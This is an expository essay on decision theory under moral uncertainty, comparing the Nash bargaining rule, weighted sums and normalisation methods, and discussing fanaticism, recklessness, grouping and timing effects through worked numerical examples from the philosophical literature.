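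*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) examines which party compromises more when two parties decide together how much risk to take. In human pairs, the bolder person moved further towards the partner's position, whereas in pairs of Llama 3.3 models with assigned personas, the more cautious one did.

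## Should choices be settled one at a time or all together?

An agent makes many decisions, and some rules give different results depending on how it groups them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who has two independent choices to make. She can kill one person or let two others die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in common-sense morality. The table gives the utility of each combination, with the utilitarian figure first:

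| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (+10, −10) | (+9, +9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, +10) |

On the utilitarian theory, killing one is only 1 unit better than letting two die, but reducing extinction risk is 19 units better than supporting homeless people. On the common-sense theory, letting two die is 19 units better than killing one, and supporting homeless people is 1 unit better than reducing extinction risk.

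Suppose Jenny treats these as two small decision problems, each with two options, and the theories disagree about which is better in each case. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst available utility, then under the Nash rule she should toss a fair coin each time, however much higher the stakes are on one theory than on the other. All four combinations are then equally likely, so the expected utility is 0 on both theories.

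If she treats the choices as one grand decision problem with four options, she lets two die and reduces extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories. The worst utility on the Pareto frontier is −10 for each theory, so this combination gives each a gain of 19, for a product of 361. The coin tosses give each a gain of 10, for a product of 100. In each choice, she takes the option preferred by the theory with much more at stake. She picks the same combination for any credence in utilitarianism between 5% and 95%.

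This result is unsurprising as a description of bargaining, since two bureaus that negotiate over a package often do better than two that negotiate item by item. But Jenny's situation is the same whether she describes it as one decision or two. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that the most fundamental description includes every decision she will ever face, but nobody can use that description. A practical rule therefore has to work on smaller descriptions, and no way of dividing up her decisions has special status. They conclude that a rule should give consistent results across many divisions, and the Nash rule doesn't.

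A weighted sum with fixed scales passes this test. In the first choice, letting two die gains 0.5 × 19 and loses 0.5 × 1, so Jenny lets them die. By the same calculation, she reduces extinction risk in the second choice. She reaches the (+9, +9) combination whether she settles the choices one at a time or together, because a combination's total is the sum of the totals for its parts. This requires the choices to be separable, meaning the value of each option doesn't depend on what she does in the other choice.

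The scales must also stay fixed across choices. If Jenny applies narrow range normalisation to each choice separately, differences of 1 and 19 both become a full range. Both choices are then ties, so the rule permits even the (−9, −9) combination.

### Agreeing before or after the facts are known

Timing can have the same effect as grouping. Suppose Jenny will face only one of her two choices, and a coin toss will determine which. Before the toss, she can plan to let two die if she gets the first choice and to reduce extinction risk if she gets the second. If she waits until after the toss, the Nash rule requires her to decide by tossing another coin. On each theory, the plan's expected value is 4.5 higher than that of waiting.

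Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that this difficulty is general. His linearity condition requires a rule to give the same expected utilities whether the parties settle before or after an uncertainty is resolved. Any rule that satisfies both this condition and Pareto optimality must be utilitarian, meaning here that it maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) showed that, for two parties, the rules satisfying both conditions are exactly the utilitarian ones that break ties in an egalitarian way.

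Normalising within each decision gives only partial protection. *Essays on Uncertainty in Public Economics and Cooperative Bargaining* (Baris, 2012) shows that the sum of range-normalised gains satisfies a weaker version of linearity, which applies only when each party's best possible gain is the same in every problem. Jenny's choices don't meet this condition, because the utilitarian theory can gain at most 1 in the first and 19 in the second.

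A long-run argument still favours the range-normalised sum. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, imagines a society that must choose one bargaining rule for an endless random sequence of future problems. Each person expects to be equally likely to have any role in each problem. For a certain class of random sequences, the range-normalised sum gives everyone the highest expected utility of any rule that ignores the units of people's utility functions. If a common scale for utility exists, a plain sum on that scale does better still. The argument is stronger for people who might trade places than for moral theories, which always keep the same role.

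### A sequence that is worse on every theory

Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory because of cases like the following, in which an agent obeys the rule at every step.

The agent starts with 50% credence in each of two theories, R and S. It knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not which. Reading the paper will raise its credence in that theory to, say, 60%. It will then face one of two choices, depending on what the paper says:

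| Paper supports | Option | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | One-sided | 5 | 1 |
| R | Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| S | One-sided | 1 | 5 |
| S | Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If the paper supports R, R is the favourite theory, and it rates the one-sided option higher, by 5 to 4. The same is true of S if the paper supports S, so the agent takes the one-sided option in both cases.

Suppose that R is true and the agent hasn't yet read the paper. Given the agent's credences, there is a 60% chance that the paper supports R and a 40% chance that it supports S. The one-sided plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the balanced option is worth 4. The figures are the same if S is true. The balanced plan therefore has a higher expected value on each theory's own scale, so the agent can tell that the one-sided plan is worse without comparing R's units with S's.

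In the first version, the available options depend on which theory the paper supports, which may seem odd. Gustafsson removes this dependence in a second version, where a separate random event determines whether the one-sided option is worth 7 on R and 1 on S, or the reverse. The balanced option is worth 6 on both. With the same credences, following the favourite theory is worth 5.3 on each theory, and always choosing the balanced option is worth 6.

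Several other rules fail in the same way. With two theories and only two options, My Favourite Option, the Borda rule, and narrow normalisation by range or variance all select the option that is better on the theory with more credence. So does Newberry and Ord's parliament, if the delegates can't trade votes on anything else. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst available utility, a Nash agent would take the one-sided option with 60% probability. Its plan is worth 3.64 on each theory in the first version, which is better than 3.4 but still worse than 4.

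A weighted sum avoids the problem if the exchange rate between R and S stays fixed. If one unit on R equals one on S, the one-sided option scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 in either case, so the agent takes the balanced option. If a unit on R is worth ten on S, the agent takes the one-sided option when the paper supports R and the balanced one when it supports S. This plan is worth 4.6 on R and 2.8 on S, so the balanced plan is not better on both. Even an arbitrary fixed rate therefore avoids the problem. Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected moral value may still be the best approach, although he doubts that anyone can justify a particular rate.

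### What the argument assumes

One of Gustafsson's premises is that options the agent can no longer reach should not affect what it ought to do now. An agent could avoid the bad sequence by rejecting this premise and ranking whole plans from the start. Both the Borda rule and range normalisation would then select the balanced plan. But after reading the paper, the agent's choice would depend partly on options it would have had if the paper had supported the other theory.

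The agent could also adopt a plan at the start and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that the agent would then be ignoring the new moral evidence, and that there is no good reason for its first plan to govern its later decisions. The first objection is weaker in this example because the agent took both possible findings into account when it made its plan. The objection is stronger when the evidence is a surprise.

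Gustafsson also assumes that each plan's value on R should be calculated using the chance that the paper supports R if R is true (60%), rather than the agent's overall estimate that it will support R (50%). Someone might prefer the 50% figure because the truth of a moral theory doesn't cause papers to appear. The one-sided plan would still lose with that figure, by 3 to 4. But Gustafsson shows that if dominance were calculated this way, banning dominated plans would also rule out maximising expected moral value in some cases, even when the theories share a scale.

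The problem can arise even when credences stay fixed. *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* (Benoît and Kornhauser 2009) describes an election for sheriff, judge and fire chief with two candidates for each post. Each of three voters supports the loser in a different contest and the winners in the other two, so every winner gets two-thirds of the votes. But if each voter cares more about the contest they lost than about the other two combined, all three would prefer to have the three losing candidates in office.

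Benoît and Kornhauser prove that this can happen under almost any rule that fills each post using only the voters' rankings of the candidates for it. If there are at least three posts, or two posts with at least three candidates for one of them, dictatorship is the only such rule that never selects a team when there is another team every voter prefers. My Favourite Theory is a dictatorship as long as the agent's credences stay the same, so this result does not rule it out. It fails in Gustafsson's case because the new paper determines which theory is the dictator.

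### One decision for a whole life

Newberry and Ord recognise the same problem in the moral parliament. If the parliament considers decisions one at a time, delegates can't give up a decision that matters little to them in return for winning a later one that matters more. The agent may then make a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series. The problem shrinks as the parliament considers more decisions together, and disappears if the parliament meets once to plan the agent's whole life. But that decision would be far too complex for the parliament to offer much practical guidance.

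More computing power would help with part of this complexity. Thirty yes-or-no decisions can be combined in more than a billion ways, but a Nash agent doesn't always have to check every combination. If the decisions are separable and lotteries are available, it only has to find one probability for each decision, and standard optimisation methods can handle thousands of probabilities.

Garrabrant's rescaling also applies here, so the Nash solution maximises a weighted sum in which each theory's multiplier is its credence divided by its gain from the whole bargain. Jenny's two theories have equal credences and equal gains, so their multipliers are equal. She can use these multipliers to make her two choices separately and still reach the (+9, +9) combination. A Nash agent that plans everything at once therefore behaves much like one that maximises a weighted sum with fixed scales.

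The calculation is much harder when decisions interact or when the agent's plan must depend on what it learns. Ten yes-or-no observations create 1,024 possible histories, and the agent may need a different action for each.

More computing power also can't make up for missing information. To find the multipliers, the agent needs to know which decisions it may face, how likely each one is and what each theory has at stake in it. If an unforeseen decision arises, the agent can keep its old multipliers, which don't take that decision into account, or it can bargain again, which brings back the problem of settling choices one at a time. And a faster computer can't work out what a parliament would decide until someone settles its rules of negotiation.

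### One preference or several

Planning across many situations also raises the question of whether a preference that applies in all of them is one component or several. In an example from the literature, a person gives a weight of 2/3 to preventing a global disaster and 1/3 to playing video games. She will face one of five equally likely situations. If she spends all her time on prevention, she does 1 unit of good in the first situation, 2 in the second, and so on up to 5. An hour of games is equally enjoyable in all of them.

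The table shows what share of her time the Nash rule assigns to prevention, if the disagreement point is zero for every component:

| Situation | Separate bargains | Games as one component | Games as five components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 67% | 100% | 80% |
| Total good (out of 15) | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Total games (out of 5) | 1.67 | 2 | 2.28 |

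If she bargains separately in each situation, she always splits her time according to the weights. If she makes one plan and counts her wish to play as a single component, she spends all her time playing in the two situations where prevention does the least good and none in the others. Both totals are higher than under separate bargains.

But her wish to play may be local. If she is in situation 5, it may be no comfort that she would have played all day in situation 1. We can represent this by splitting the wish into five components, one for each situation, each with a weight of 1/15. The Nash rule then maximises 10 × log(total good) plus the sum of the logarithms of her playing time in the five situations. If the total good is 10, moving a little time from games to prevention in situation 4 raises the first term at a rate of 10 × 4/10 = 4 and lowers the second at a rate of 1 divided by her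 playing time. The rates are equal when she plays for a quarter of the time. By the same reasoning, she plays for half the time in situation 2 and a fifth in situation 5. These shares produce a total good of 10, as assumed.

Splitting the timber goal into two goals with identical utilities made no difference to the result under the Nash rule. Splitting the wish to play into five parts does change the result, because the parts have different utility functions. Which version is right depends on whether the person would accept no games in one situation in return for more games in others. If she would, her wish to play is one component, and otherwise it is several. Her choices over lotteries may help to show which, since someone who wants some playing time in every situation would prefer an even spread to a larger total concentrated in two of them.

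A range-normalised sum over all five situations is consistent, since it gives the same answer for one component or five. But the person then plays only in situation 1 and spends all her time on prevention in the other four, where her local wish to play is not satisfied at all.

### When to set the scales

An agent that normalises once for its whole future must also decide when to do it. Suppose one goal's utility will be 0 or 1 by the end of tomorrow, and nothing afterwards can change it by more than 0.0000000001. A second goal has a utility of 1 if the agent repeats the same action every day for ten years, and 0 otherwise. If the agent normalises today by the range of utilities it can still achieve, both goals have a range of 1. If it waits two days, the first goal's remaining range is 0.0000000001, so normalisation multiplies that goal's utilities by ten billion.

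Suppose the ten-year routine would take away the first goal's last 0.0000000001 of utility. On today's scales, this loss is negligible. On the scales set two days later, it counts as much as the whole routine, and the agent would abandon the routine if the first goal had even a slightly larger weight. An agent that keeps renormalising can therefore start projects and later abandon them to avoid losses it first treated as negligible.

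Setting the scales once prevents this, but the result depends on when they are set. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use the agent's fundamental prior to avoid choosing a date. Gustafsson replies that it is implausible for a conscientious person's duties today to depend on their past credences. He thinks the earlier problems return if the agent instead uses its current credences about which options will be available.

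The moment at which the agent sets its scales matters even more if its power is growing. Suppose one goal's utility rises in proportion to resources, while another's has sharply diminishing returns. If the agent's share of the world's resources grows from one eight-billionth to all of them, the first goal's range grows about eight billion times, while the second's might only double. If the agent set its scales before this growth, the first goal would determine almost all of its later choices. If it set them after the growth, the two goals would have equal ranges.

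## When does one goal still swamp the others?

Under a weighted sum with fixed scales, a component's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the size of its utilities, so a component with a tiny weight can decide the outcome if its utilities are large enough. Suppose an agent could quadruple a population of 8 billion while halving its average happiness from 1 to 0.5. Average utilitarianism counts this as a loss of 0.5, and total utilitarianism counts it as a gain of 8 billion. If the agent sets the scales so that both views value extra happiness equally in a world with one inhabitant, it goes ahead whenever its credence in the total view is above about one in 16 billion. If it sets them to match in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, it declines whenever its credence in the average view is above about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰.

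Swamping can also occur when there is an obvious way to match the scales. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* describes an agent with 99.9999% credence in utilitarianism and 0.0001% in a near-absolutist theory, which forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The natural assumption is that both theories value saving a life equally, and that the second adds a very strong reason not to lie. On that assumption, the agent should lie only to save more than 10⁹⁴ lives.

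Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human. If an insect's suffering might matter as much as a person's, even a very small credence that insects are sentient is enough to make them her main concern. She therefore devotes nearly all her time and money to a cause she thinks is probably worthless.

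Whether insects are sentient is partly a factual question. If Heiyau is certain that all suffering counts and doubts only whether insects suffer, she has a single component, so no rule for combining components can change her decision. Such rules can help only if she doubts whether insect suffering matters.

### A definition of fanaticism

The literature on moral uncertainty calls swamping fanaticism. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define it formally. Their example is a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. It can see a collapsed person in the right room. Four people live in the left room, with a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory and 1% in a duty-based theory:

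| Option | Utilitarian | Duty-based | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The weighted sum sends the robot to the right room, against the theory that has 99% of its credence.

A low-weight component can sometimes reasonably decide a case. For example, if two components with equal weights have exactly opposite preferences, a third with a weight of 1% can break the tie. Szabo and colleagues therefore define fanaticism as a general weakness of a rule. A rule is k-fanatical if, for any options and existing components, someone could add new components with a combined weight of at most k that would dictate the agent's ranking, meaning that the new components determine the ranking on their own and the existing ones disagree with it. A rule that is k-fanatical for every k, however small, is called Pascalian, after Pascal's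 wager.

Szabo and colleagues prove that the weighted sum is Pascalian. So is maximin, which ignores weights and picks the option whose lowest rating is highest. They propose two alternatives:

- The trimmed mean ignores the highest and lowest ratings of each option, up to a fixed share k of the weight at each end, and adds up the rest. Components with a combined weight of k or less can't swamp the others, but components with more than k can.
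- The highest median rates each option by its weighted median, the rating with at most half the weight above it and at most half below. It is not fanatical for any k below 0.5.

With k set at 10%, the trimmed mean sends the robot to the left room. But the rule has a sharp threshold. The robot ignores the duty-based theory at a credence of 10%, but at 11% it counts the theory's ratings in full and goes right. The median has the opposite fault to the weighted sum, because any component with more than half the weight determines the choice, however much is at stake for the others. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

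Both alternatives also need more information than a weighted sum, because they compare levels of utility across components as well as differences in utility. Suppose three equally weighted components rate option A at 0, 2 and 5, and option B at 1, 3 and 1. The medians are 2 and 1, so A wins. Subtracting 10 from both of the third component's ratings leaves its preferences unchanged but changes the medians to 0 and 1, so B wins. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have no fixed zero point, so the agent would have to find one for every component.

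### When disagreement is much worse for one side

Under the Nash rule, scaling up a component's utilities doesn't give it more influence. But a component with a small weight can still dominate the outcome if disagreement would be bad enough for the others.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt state the exact condition. Suppose there are two options, A and B, and lotteries between them are available. The first component has weight p₁ and prefers A, and the second has a small weight p₂ and prefers B. The disagreement utilities are d₁ and d₂, and both components prefer B to disagreement. The Nash rule selects B outright if:

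p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) / (u₁(B) − d₁)] × [(u₂(B) − d₂) / (u₂(B) − u₂(A))]

The first fraction compares what the first component loses by conceding B with what it still gains over disagreement. If disagreement would be very bad for the component, this fraction is close to zero, and even a very small p₂ can satisfy the condition.

For example, suppose the timber goal has a weight of 99% and the wildlife goal 1%. Logging everything has utilities of (1, 0), the full reserve has (0, 1), and the disagreement point is (−200, 0). The first fraction is 1/200 and the second is 1, so their product is 0.005. This is smaller than the ratio of the wildlife weight to the timber weight, which is 1/99, or about 0.0101. The planner therefore creates a full reserve with certainty.

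In the product, moving from logging to the reserve lowers timber's gain over disagreement by only 0.5%, from 201 to 200, while wildlife's gain rises from 0 to 1. The chance of a reserve rises gradually as disagreement gets worse for timber, from 1% when timber's disagreement utility is 0 to 10% at −9, 50% at −49 and 100% at −99 or below.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that this result is unsurprising under bargaining, since the component with the large weight is in a very weak position. But that explanation won't reassure anyone who objects to a 1% theory determining the outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it unclear whether the condition holds in real cases such as insect suffering, because nobody has settled how to choose the disagreement point.

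### Threats

If the components are real subagents, a component with a small weight can try to make disagreement worse for the others. Suppose the wildlife bureau threatens to let the forest and the sawmill burn unless it gets its way. The fire would put timber's utility at −200. If the planner uses this threat as the disagreement point, the bureau gets the full reserve.

The threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the bureau. The planner still chooses the reserve if the fire would leave wildlife at −1, a loss as large as its gain from the reserve, but at −2 the chance of a reserve falls to 3%. A threat therefore works best for a component that has little to lose, or that can do a lot of damage at little loss to itself.

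A person's moral theories can't make threats, and the person can choose a disagreement point that doesn't include any. But an extreme preference can have the same effect as a threat. Suppose a third plan has a timber utility of −20,000 and a wildlife utility of 1.01, slightly above the reserve's. If the disagreement point is the random dictator, this plan has a 1% chance of being chosen, which lowers timber's disagreement utility to about −199. The Nash rule then selects the full reserve, even though the third plan is the wildlife goal's true favourite and not a threat.

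The same plan causes trouble in a moral parliament. Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament resists fanaticism because a theory's number of delegates depends only on its credence, so it can't gain influence by assigning high stakes to every decision. But if 99 timber delegates believe that a lottery will decide, they will think the single wildlife delegate has a 1% chance of imposing the third plan. For timber, that is an expected loss of about 200, so they would rather all vote for the reserve. The agent actually takes the option with the most votes, so the third plan would have lost by 99 to 1. The belief in the lottery is meant to protect minorities, but here it leads the majority to make a concession to avoid a risk that doesn't exist.

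### Majorities and split votes

Under ordinary plurality voting, a component with 51% of the delegates wins every vote. The imagined lottery prevents this only when the delegates can reach a deal, which they couldn't do in the original forest vote.

A small party can also win a plurality vote. Suppose 32 components have three delegates each, and each component favours a slightly different moderate plan. The remaining four delegates favour a plan that everyone else considers terrible. If the moderate delegates believe that a lottery weighted by votes will choose the plan, they have no reason to unite, because the terrible plan has a 4% chance however they divide their votes. The terrible plan then wins with four votes out of 100, unless the moderates can win over its supporters with concessions.

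### Goals that want one particular option

Normalisation prevents a component from swamping the others merely by having large utilities. But it can give a lot of power to a component that gives every option but one the same utility. Suppose the planner has 1,000 forest plans, and exactly one would save an old shrine. A shrine goal gives this plan a utility of 1 and the others a utility of 0. The utilities of a second goal, timber, follow a normal distribution.

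With N equally weighted plans, the shrine goal's mean is 1/N and its standard deviation is √(N − 1)/N. This puts the shrine plan √(N − 1) standard deviations above the mean, or about 32 for 1,000 plans. The best of 1,000 values drawn from a normal distribution is, on average, only about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

Suppose the shrine plan is average for timber. Under variance normalisation, choosing it over the best timber plan gains about 32 standard deviations on the shrine goal and loses 3.2 on the timber goal. The agent therefore chooses the shrine plan if the shrine goal's weight w satisfies 32w > 3.2(1 − w), which means a weight above about 9%. With a million plans, the shrine plan is 1,000 standard deviations above average on the shrine goal and the best timber plan is only about 4.9 above average on the timber goal, so a weight of 0.5% is enough.

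The same calculation gives the following thresholds for the other methods:

| Method | Weight needed, 1,000 plans | Weight needed, 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Max-mean | 50% | 50% |
| Range | 33% | 33% |
| Variance | 9% | 0.5% |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.6% | 0.0009% |
| Median deviation | 0.4% | 0.0006% |
| Mean-min | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

These figures assume there are only two goals, all plans count equally, and the shrine plan is average for timber. If the shrine plan is instead timber's worst, the thresholds under variance normalisation roughly double, to 17% and 1%. If timber's utilities had more extreme values than a normal distribution, its favourite plan would be further above the mean and the shrine goal would need more weight.

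Adding copies of other plans doesn't help the shrine goal if the planner gives each plan a share of the space of possibilities. Only the shrine plan's share then matters, and in the first case it is 0.1%.

Measuring variance over many decisions can make the problem worse. Suppose every decision has 1,000 plans, but only one decision in 100 includes a plan that would save the shrine. The shrine goal's average variance is then 100 times smaller, so normalisation multiplies its utilities by another factor of ten. When a shrine plan is available, a weight of about 1% is enough for the shrine goal to determine the choice.

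Someone who accepts the principle of equal say could defend this result. Every goal gets the same total influence, and the shrine goal's is all concentrated on one plan, which leaves it none over the choice among the other 999. This defence is reasonable when an agent makes many decisions and the shrine rarely comes up. It is much weaker when the agent makes one large, irreversible choice, because there are no other decisions in which the shrine goal's indifference would give the timber goal more influence.

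Range normalisation avoids the worst of this problem, but it gives more influence to theories that divide options into two groups, such as the absolutist theory about lying.

### Goals with no upper limit

A component whose utilities have no upper limit can have a stronger effect. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of 10 years, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the prize by ten and reduce the chance of getting it by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, and predictably dies that night.

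Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of some sufficiently large finite prize. A theory that ranks options by expected value is reckless exactly when the value it assigns to prizes has no upper limit.

They then show that an agent with any credence in a reckless theory must also be reckless if the agent and every theory rank gambles by expected utility and the agent respects the Pareto principle. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with a positive weight for each. If one function has no upper limit, neither does the sum, however small that function's weight. This can fail when another theory considers the same prizes as bad as the first considers them good, so that the two cancel out.

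The argument doesn't depend on how the agent compares theories, so changing the exchange rate doesn't avoid its conclusion. If an unbounded theory has a finite variance, broad variance normalisation gives it a fixed multiplier. Fixed multipliers protect the agent from inconsistent choices, but they also leave it reckless. Narrow normalisation can avoid this recklessness by changing the multipliers with each decision, but those changes make the agent's choices cycle. Beckstead and Thomas note that My Favourite Theory avoids the result by rejecting the Pareto principle, and they suggest that their argument could count in its favour.

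The Nash rule resists swamping better than a weighted sum does. Suppose two components have weights of 99% and 1%, and a safe option gives each a gain of 1 over the disagreement point. A long shot has a 10% chance of giving the first component 1 and the second y, and otherwise gives both nothing. On these scales, the weighted sum is higher for the long shot once y is above 901, while the Nash product is higher only when y is above 10¹⁰⁰. If the agent can also mix the two options, it takes the long shot with a probability of only about 1%, however large y is. In this case the first component loses about 1% of its gain, which matches the second component's weight.

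### Very large universes

Some goals have much more at stake in a large universe than in a small one. Total utilitarianism values each additional happy life equally, so its stakes grow with the number of lives the universe can support, while an egoist's stakes hardly change.

Suppose an agent has 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism, and the universe is equally likely to be small or a billion times larger. If the theories bargain before the agent knows the universe's size, with a disagreement point of zero, total utilitarianism trades its 10% share of the resources in the small universe for a 20% share in the large one. This nearly doubles total utilitarianism's expected utility, and egoism still gets 90% of the resources on average. If the agent then learns that it lives in the small universe, total utilitarianism controls none of the resources.

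Wei Dai has argued that this may describe our situation. If our universe can support only a limited amount of life and computation, a total utilitarian might reason that their theory should already have traded away its influence here for influence in larger universes. They would then act as if they had made that trade. Wei Dai returns to the argument in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, but grants that a total utilitarian may have reasons to reject it.

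The problem is another version of the question of whether to bargain before or after the facts are known. If the components bargain early, a goal with enormous potential stakes may lose all its influence in the agent's actual world. A weighted sum gives a similar division in the small universe, where egoism wins by 0.9 to 0.1 if the agent matches the theories' scales there. But in the large universe total utilitarianism then gets everything, compared with 20% under the Nash rule.

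In a 2019 comment on richard_ngo's question about moral parliaments, Wei Dai called this a central open problem for the model and for moral uncertainty in general. He was surprised that philosophers had written so little about it. Another commenter suggested giving all delegates the same discount rate, which sets how much less they value the future than the present, but suspected that similar problems could appear in other forms. The example above supports that suspicion because it involves no discounting.

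### The cost of avoiding swamping

An agent that ignores stakes entirely also makes choices that seem wrong. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism. If this person only slightly prefers meat, it seems reasonable to abstain. They think abstaining may be reasonable even with much lower credence in the second view. A person who is almost certain of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, might still refuse to kill someone for a somewhat greater good because of lingering doubt. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore leave open whether fanaticism is always a fault.

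Beckstead and Thomas show that there is a price for ruling it out. Their argument, which builds on Beckstead's 2013 thesis, is that any theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, in the sense above.
- It is timid, which means that it sometimes refuses a tiny reduction in the chance of a prize, no matter how much larger the prize becomes.
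- It is non-transitive, so A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

The devil's offers show why. If the theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight reduction in its probability. A series of such trades leads from a guaranteed prize to a tiny chance of a vast one. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the guaranteed prize, so the theory is reckless.

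The most natural timid theories put an upper limit on value. Beckstead and Thomas object that timid theories can make the best action depend on events in distant regions of space and time that the agent can't affect. For example, if the total value of the world has a limit, the value of saving a life depends on how much good already exists elsewhere.

Recklessness has its own drawbacks. With a few further assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They can create an excellent finite utopia or spend their resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably keep searching, even as they become more certain that they will fail.

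Newberry and Ord accept that their parliament belongs in the third group, since its votes can form a cycle. They describe this drawback as almost necessary to avoid fanaticism, and suggest that philosophers also explore timid approaches to moral uncertainty.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the paradox differently in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He regards formal decision theory as a tool that people can set aside without being irrational when it gives bad results, as it does when values are huge. This plausibly describes how sensible people behave, and Heiyau could use it to justify ignoring insects. But she would still need a way to tell whether the tool has broken or a small credence in a serious wrong should change her mind.

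## How can the agent end up with an outcome that none of its goals favours?

When one goal swamps the others, at least that goal gets what it wants. A rule for combining goals can also lead to an outcome that no goal favours. This can mean several things:

- The outcome is no component's favourite, though every component may rate it well.
- Nearly every component rates the outcome as terrible.
- The outcome is Pareto-dominated by another available option.

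An outcome that no goal ranks first is often the right choice, and it is plainly a mistake only if it is dominated. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

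| Option | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Value if only humans count | Value if both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both theories, but its weighted sum is 73.5, compared with 50 for either alternative. Suppose Susan could also pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought about the question for much longer. If the letter is always right and $5 is worth less than one unit of welfare, then on both theories, buying the letter and following its advice is better than splitting the drug. Like splitting the drug, this plan is not the best option on either theory, because on each it would be better to treat the right patient and keep the $5.

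An outcome that nearly every component rates as terrible is harder to judge. If four delegates out of 100 win a plurality vote because the others scatter their votes, the result may be terrible for the other 96, but the four like it best, so no other plan is better for everyone. Objecting to the result requires a view on how to weigh a few components' gains against many components' losses.

Choosing a dominated option is a mistake by the agent's own standards. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, a diner would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't sure. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be inappropriate for her to order the foie gras, because the risotto is better on one view and worse on neither. My Favourite Theory allows her to order either, because the theory she finds most plausible treats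 the two meals as equally good.

### A compromise that is bad for everyone

Suppose an agent gives two goals equal weight and has three options, with utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0.01). It can't use lotteries, and the disagreement point is each goal's worst available utility, (0, 0). The Nash rule selects (0.01, 0.01), which is barely better than the worst option for either goal, because the product of the gains is zero for the other two options. However large one goal's gain is, it can't make up for the other gaining nothing. The rule can select a poor mixed-use plan for the forest for the same reason. A weighted sum would favour either of the other options, since it is 0.5 for each of them and 0.01 for the compromise.

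Lotteries remove the problem. A coin toss between the extremes has expected utilities of (0.5, 0.5) and a product of 0.25, so it is much better than the compromise for both goals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that the agent can mix its options in this way, so their version of the rule would never choose (0.01, 0.01). The problem remains for anyone who wants to use the Nash product but thinks an agent shouldn't settle moral questions by chance.

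A tiny change in the disagreement point also changes the result. If disagreement would leave each goal at −0.001 instead of 0, each extreme option scores √(1.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.032 and the compromise scores 0.011, so the agent picks one of the extremes. This switch happens once both disagreement utilities fall below about −0.0001. If the random dictator sets the disagreement point, at (0.5, 0.5), each of the three options is worse than disagreement for at least one goal, so none is eligible and the rule gives no answer without lotteries.

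It is hard to defend a choice that depends on a difference of 0.0001 in the utilities of a hypothetical breakdown in bargaining. An agent that can't use lotteries should therefore be wary of the Nash rule when the only compromise is a poor one.

### All-or-nothing gambles

The Nash rule penalises uneven divisions of expected utility among the components, but it doesn't penalise ordinary risk. Suppose a safe option gives two theories utilities of (5, 5), and a gamble has an even chance of (10, 10) or (0, 0). The gamble's expected utilities are also (5, 5), so the rule ranks the two options equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the rule, because an action that will turn out either superbly or disastrously according to every theory can rank as high as one that is safe according to every theory.

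The weighted sum and each theory also rank these options equally. A theory on which the disaster was worse would give it a lower utility. The example therefore shows that the Nash rule lacks the kind of safety that might have made it attractive, but not that it is riskier than a weighted sum.

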